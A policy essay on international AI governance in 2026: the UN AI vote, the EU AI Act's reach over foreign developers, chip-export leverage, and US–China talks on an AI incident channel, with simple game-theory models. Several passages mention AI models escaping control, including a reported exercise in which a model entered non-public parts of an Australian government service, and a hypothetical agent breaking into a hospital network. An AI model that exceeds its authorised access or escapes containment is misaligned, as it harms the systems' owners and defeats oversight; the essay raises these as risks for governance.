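The 79–57 UN vote on AI reported in early December took place in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters. The UN recorded it in a press release dated 25 November, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on that release, gives 47 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and reported the result while it was still 24 November in New York.

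Russia wrote a draft UN General Assembly resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and development. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. If passed, it would be only a recommendation and would not limit what any company may train.

Norway voted against the Russian draft two months after asking UN members to consider a new institution. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, described the text as an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Because these governments were rejecting a Russian text, the vote is weak evidence of whether they would support an institution of their own design, but it does show how hard it would be to create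 one by consensus.

Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in making the rules, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. An institution that tested models mainly for rich countries would probably lose developing countries' support.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU has gone further than the UN by making compliance with its AI rules a condition of selling in its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there for officials to deal with.

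The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must test the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce any serious risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents.

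The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code if needed. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Consider a developer with €50 billion in yearly revenue. Its largest possible fine would be €1.5 billion. If the required tests cost €200 million a year, it would do better to run them. If the Commission demanded changes that cost €3 billion, paying the fine would be cheaper, so the power to remove the model from the market matters more than the fine. A developer that expects this will compare the cost of complying, *c*, with the profit it would lose by leaving. It stays when

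*c* < *sP*

where *P* is its worldwide profit and *s* is the share that comes from Europe. With a profit of €25 billion, a fifth of it European, the EU could impose costs of up to €5 billion a year before the developer did better to leave.

The EU AI Act has large gaps in its coverage of frontier training. It exempts military AI and generally does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that used a powerful model only inside its own laboratory could arguably avoid the Act entirely. If a developer withdrew from the European market, Europeans would still be at risk from a model that escaped its control in California.

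### Enforcement so far

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a foreign developer under these rules. This is unsurprising, because it has had the power to do so for only four months and must first investigate and hear the company's defence.

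So far the Act has worked mainly through a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code details how a developer can meet its duties, for example by defining unacceptable levels of risk and letting outside evaluators examine the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law. No leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories. The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it must still obey the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

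Two Italian cases under European privacy law illustrate how foreign developers may respond to a regulator's order. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In January 2025 the same regulator questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered a block, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's models and run them.

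Companies can also offer Europeans less instead of changing what they do elsewhere. Meta has withheld some of its models from the EU since 2024, citing uncertainty about the bloc's rules. If the EU required a three-month delay for more testing, a developer might delay its model's release only in Europe.

The American government may also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a different law, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law. The Commission has to weigh the risk that a large fine on an American AI developer could bring a stronger response.

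### Chipmaking equipment

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits, and the Dutch government has never licensed their export to China. In principle, the government could also block their export to any chipmaker that supplied AI developers who rejected inspection. This would affect American companies through their Taiwanese chip supplier.

This would be slow to take effect. TSMC could keep using the machines it already has, although they need ASML's engineers and spare parts. The United States could also retaliate directly, because an ASML subsidiary makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan would lightly start such a dispute with a country it relies on for its defence.

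China can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned that they would have to halt production. The Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

A milder use of the same position could be more valuable. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea all supply parts of the chipmaking process that would be hard to replace. Together they could require every buyer of their equipment to report how many advanced AI chips it makes and who receives them. That would create much of the chip registry that treaty drafters want, without the United States or China having to sign anything first. Of the four countries, only the Netherlands and Germany signed the September call when it was launched.

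### Data centres and public money

A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory even if a foreign company uses it. In 2025 OpenAI announced large data centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries later signed the call. Either could make access for inspectors a condition of a building permit or a grid connection. Norway could also offer one of its sites to test the verification methods that exist only as designs and pilots.

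But developers can choose where to build, so a country that asked too much would lose the project. By early 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI had catalogued, and China had about 15 percent. The United Arab Emirates also needs American export licences for the most advanced chips, so the US government can set its own conditions.

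Public bodies in the EU could agree, without a treaty, to buy AI only from developers that accept independent testing. They spend about 14 percent of the EU's economic output on goods and services, and a developer that refused would lose sales in health, education and administration.

Some signatories also hold shares in AI developers through state funds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The funds could have asked the companies for the independent evaluation that their governments called for seven months later. State funds that compete for a place in these deals have little reason to make demands alone, but Singapore and the Emirates could agree to make the same demands.

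### Starting without the two largest powers

*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) gives the most systematic argument for acting without waiting for others. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms for controlling powerful organisations or technologies and found that almost every one began as a single rule adopted by one party before the rest. He proposes that one laboratory act first, with contracts, an independent body and law to follow. The finding is encouraging, but the study includes only mechanisms that got started, so it does not show how many similar first steps led nowhere.

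A coalition would also have more bargaining power than the EU has alone. The United States and China make up a little over 40 percent of the world economy, and other countries make up the rest. If the developer in the earlier example earned half its profit in the coalition's markets instead of a fifth, the most it could lose by leaving would rise from €5 billion to €12.5 billion a year.

| Condition for selling in the market | Assumed yearly cost to the developer | EU alone | Wider coalition |
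|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of each model | €0.2 billion | Complies | Complies |
| Three-month delay to every release, worldwide | €8 billion | Leaves | Complies |
| No models more powerful than today's | €20 billion | Leaves | Leaves |

The costs are invented, but their order is realistic. Governments could probably secure testing, and perhaps some delay, in exchange for access to these markets, but halting frontier training would cost a developer more than the markets are worth. The developer's own government might also forbid it to comply. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements and to halt the most dangerous research. These governments can exclude companies, but they mostly cannot halt the research because it takes place elsewhere.

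The case against a partial treaty is strongest when the treaty would cap training. A cap that excluded the United States and China would bind Mistral and a few other trailing companies while the leaders continued training. If Britain joined, the cap would also cover Google DeepMind's work in London, but Google could move that work to California. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, has the same defect, since none of the more than 70 countries that have joined it has nuclear weapons.

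Partial treaties can also lose members when countries outside them become more threatening. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they wanted mines to defend their borders. Governments that limited their AI while their rivals did not could come under similar pressure.

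US opposition is likely to last. During a 2025 UN vote on military AI, the American delegation warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A body that only tested models and collected incident reports would be harder to describe as centralized control than one that licensed training runs.

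Governments could deal with part of this problem by letting duties to test models and report incidents take effect once a modest number of countries had ratified, while any cap on training waited until the United States and China had both joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 suggests how this could work. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Its organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty enters into force. An AI body without the United States and China would face a similar limit, and it would have less to observe from outside.

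## The United States and China in the 2026 talks

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, more than two years after their first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement was the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries before the new talks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, mainly because of its staffing.

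Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. They discussed AI again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Washington, September 2026

Officials prepared the September agreement in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

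When the visit ended, the White House announced that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". They had also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". International Business Times' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both results in full.

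The Chinese release, summarised in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), contains the same two results but refers to "AI" throughout. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace that term with "super intelligence". The new term could cause trouble in a later agreement, because readers might take a limit on "super intelligence" to cover all AI or only systems far beyond human ability.

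The Chinese release also mentions a planned memorandum between the two militaries on preventing and handling crises, but does not connect it to AI.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs but quoted a Beijing analyst who thought regular contact between officials could make relations more durable. This hope is reasonable because the Geneva dialogue had depended on a few people who soon left.

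### What the incident channel still lacks

The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, argues that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

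Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters an American hospital's network. If Beijing warned Washington within an hour, American officials could treat the intrusion as an accident. But without an agreed rule, Chinese officials might wait until they understood what had happened, and the Americans might discover the intrusion before any warning came.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations from logogram, proposes a channel limited to technical information about shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties. The two governments would handle attacks on each other through other channels. Officials would also use the channel for routine exchanges, so that it works when they need it. Participation would be voluntary, which makes the proposal easier to accept but leaves a government free to stay silent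 about an embarrassing accident.

The two countries' existing crisis channels have a poor record. In August 2022 China cancelled military maritime talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless recommend learning from the same maritime talks, which began in 1998. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks resumed after the 2022 cancellation. But China has been most likely to stop talking during political crises, when an AI channel would be most valuable.

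### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed "SI" and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition". His support for minimum guardrails was a small change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. But on the same day as the NBC interview, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

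The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions that he gave. The broader one requires that humans always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the narrower one requires only that no "major military operation" begin without a human.

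The difference could affect weapons already in service. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. The broader version might require navies to change how they use these guns, while the narrower one probably would not.

The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention guardrails or an agreement on military decisions. Official summaries leave a lot out, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong, but the only evidence for the military agreement comes from the American side. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep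 humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Next exchange by November | Next round in November | Officials discussed AI in September and the leaders did so in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Promised, with no public operating rules |
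| Testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice | Not listed | No announced result |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Both leaders favour them | Not mentioned | Discussed but not defined |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed | AI should remain under human control | A spoken agreement, by the American account |

It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate November session. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Two days before that meeting, the governments had not announced a date for a session of their own officials.

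### Whether any of this binds a developer

Nothing the two governments agreed to in Washington or Shenzhen binds frontier developers. The statements record what the governments intend to do, and neither country has made them law. OpenAI or DeepSeek could begin a larger training run without breaching them.

The incident channel could still affect developers indirectly, because a government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident. EconoTimes reports that during an internal OpenAI exercise in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have needed prompt notice from OpenAI in order to warn Beijing.

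California law gives large developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents to a state office. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours. The early-warning system that the White House task force plans to build could narrow this gap.

Both governments have shown that they can stop a company quickly. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic in June, and in November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A treaty would require each government to promise the other that it would use this power in agreed circumstances, and neither has made that promise.

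### The American position on a treaty

The Trump administration wants to talk to China about AI but rejects international control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. At home it relies on voluntary measures such as the White House Accord.

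This position leaves some room for an agreement between the two countries alone. A rule that humans must approve major military operations limits AI, and the administration presents it as an achievement. The administration probably accepts the rule because no outside body would enforce it. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over most decisions, which might answer part of Kratsios's objection, but the inspectors in American data centres would still be a problem.

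Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

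The Act would bind American developers without a treaty. But American law cannot bind a company that works only in China, so the United States would be stopping first. The bill also looks unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because he could veto it and an override would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Public campaigns have drawn support from both parties. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised presidents Obama and Biden. Such support could help a treaty pass the Senate, where it would need votes from both parties, but a president would have to negotiate one first.

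### China's position on a treaty

China supports international rules in principle and wants them made mainly at the United Nations. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether talks with the United States would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo said China would also keep talking to Washington.

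In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing AI with developing countries and coordinating national rules, and did not include a cap on training. China has since built support for its approach and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) see that summer's meetings as evidence that the two powers are moving further apart on international governance.

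China prefers to work through the UN, which gives it an advantage because many developing countries share its views and it has a veto in the Security Council. Supporting UN rules may also require little of China, since it does not have to limit its own developers while Washington refuses to accept those rules.

Chinese officials appear to have real concerns about American AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that they have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models strictly enough.

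Chinese developers face tighter rules before releasing a product than American companies do. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The authorities had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. Under the accompanying technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions.

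But much of this testing concerns political content, and the 2023 rules do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train and use a dangerous model internally without going through the process. Foreign governments also have no right to check how China applies its rules, so strict domestic controls cannot reassure Washington the way inspections could.

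### Why each government might refuse to stop first

A table shows how two governments can end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for now.

| | China holds back | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
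| **United States continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, the United States gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If China continues, the United States gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. The United States therefore does better to continue whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both continue and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

American leaders often talk as if this table described their situation. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has said the main thing in AI is beating China. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to AFP's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026), officials and analysts describe a future shaped by one country's AI or the other's.

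China has a further reason to continue developing frontier AI, because a halt today would preserve the American lead, as the Baruch Plan would have done with atomic weapons. The United States would risk losing that lead if it stopped alone.

Fear of a shared disaster changes the numbers. Suppose both governments believe that continued development could lead to a catastrophe that would hurt both countries, whoever caused it. If they value that risk at 2 whenever at least one of them continues, the table becomes:

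| | China holds back | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **United States continues** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now neither wants to cheat on a partner that holds back, because continuing brings 2 instead of 3. But if China continues, the United States still does better to continue as well, since 0 is better than −1. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If *q* is the probability that the other side will hold back, a government should do the same when

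3*q* − (1 − *q*) > 2*q*

which is true when *q* is more than one half. Reliable inspections could supply that confidence, and so could a long record of kept promises.

Verification can also help when the governments do not fear a disaster, but only if they respond to what inspectors find. In the first table, a government that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices. It gets only 2 if the other side discovers the cheating before the banned system is built and resumes its own work. If the probability of such a discovery is *v*, cheating yields 4 − 2*v* on average. Keeping the agreement yields 3, so cheating is the worse choice when *v* is above one half.

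A government would stop without waiting for the other only if it thought its own restraint would greatly reduce the danger. If two competing programmes carried twice the risk of one, the value when both continued would fall from 0 to −2. Stopping alone, at −1, would then be better than continuing as well.

The fear also has to be mutual. If China valued the risk at only 0.5, it would continue, because it would get 3.5 by doing so while the United States held back. The United States would then continue too, despite its greater fear.

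Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Neither man's public comments suggest he would stop first. Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Their argument would hold if the second table described the situation, but the two governments do not yet behave as if it does.

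The table does not show that governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can start with small promises and see who keeps them. It also treats each country as a single player, but Google or DeepSeek may have different interests from its government, and officials may learn what a company is doing only after it has done it.

### The November chip rule

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The main change concerned data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had rented American chips they could not import. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November,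 the day Trump and Xi met.

Losing this access could hurt Chinese developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely. The United States could in principle offer to restore access if China accepted inspections or a cap on training.

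The two countries have bargained over export controls before. In October 2025, China agreed to suspend new export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In return, the United States suspended a rule that had extended US export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both suspensions were for one year.

The Trump administration has not publicly offered to relax the November rule in exchange for limits on AI. Bessent described the rule as a way to put "proper chip restrictions" in place and said military safeguards were separate from competition. Without such an offer, the rule gives Washington little leverage for an agreement.

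The value of American chips to China may also be falling. The most advanced chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Asia Times reports that commentators in China argue further restrictions will only make the country self-sufficient sooner. If they are right, the United States will have less to offer each year, so it would do better to bargain soon.

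The rule could also make inspections harder. When Chinese developers rent American chips, the data center's owner knows who the customer is and can measure how much computing they use. If those developers move the work to Chinese chips at home, foreign governments will see less of it. Tighter limits also make smuggling more profitable, and smuggled chips are the hardest for inspectors to find.

Supporters of controls can reply, as supporters of a US-led coalition do, that a longer lead would give the United States time to slow down. But seeking that lead would also make an agreement with China less likely, because Chinese leaders will suspect that any proposed limit has the same purpose as the chip rule.

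Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends discussing export controls separately, so that technical experts can share information without bargaining over it. This separation makes sense for a channel for discussing AI incidents, which both countries want. China would give up much more by accepting a cap on training, so negotiators would find it harder to keep chip export controls out of talks about one.

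### The comparison with early US–Soviet arms control

Berkowitz notes that some observers have compared the planned incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link.

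The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. A Soviet commander might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. An AI channel between the United States and China could prevent a similar mistake about a cyberattack.

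The United States and the Soviet Union reached limited agreements after setting up their hotline. An August 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and in 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents. They first limited the number of their long-range missile launchers in 1972, nine years after the hotline.

| Step | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China on AI |
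|---|---|---|
| Direct contact in a crisis | 1963 | Promised in September 2026 |
| First narrow prohibition | 1963, on most nuclear tests | Spoken agreement on military decisions in November 2026, by the American account |
| Agreed list of accidents to report | 1971 | None |
| Limits on the main capability | 1972 | None |
| Regular inspections on each other's territory | After a 1987 treaty | None |

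Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Cold War supports this, and it also suggests that the two countries could make some progress before they solve verification. The 1963 test ban covered atmospheric tests, the larger of which each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. An early AI agreement could likewise be limited to conduct that each country can observe for itself.

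The hotline came before the limits on missiles, but that does not show that it led to them. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals that could survive a first strike, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Those changes probably mattered more than the hotline. The United States and China cannot use satellites to see what each other's data centres are computing.

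Early contact did not slow the arms race either. The Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled between 1963 and 1972. The 1972 agreement then limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted more warheads to each missile. A cap on training compute would have a similar weakness, because developers could still improve their algorithms.

If the people who expect superintelligence soon are right, nine years would be far too long for AI, but the next practical step need not take that long. The 1971 agreement required warnings of several kinds of events, including an unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems. A similar list for AI might start with a model escaping from a test into another country's computers, or a criminal group stealing a frontier model. Officials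 could draft this list for the Miami summit without settling whether either country will ever limit training.
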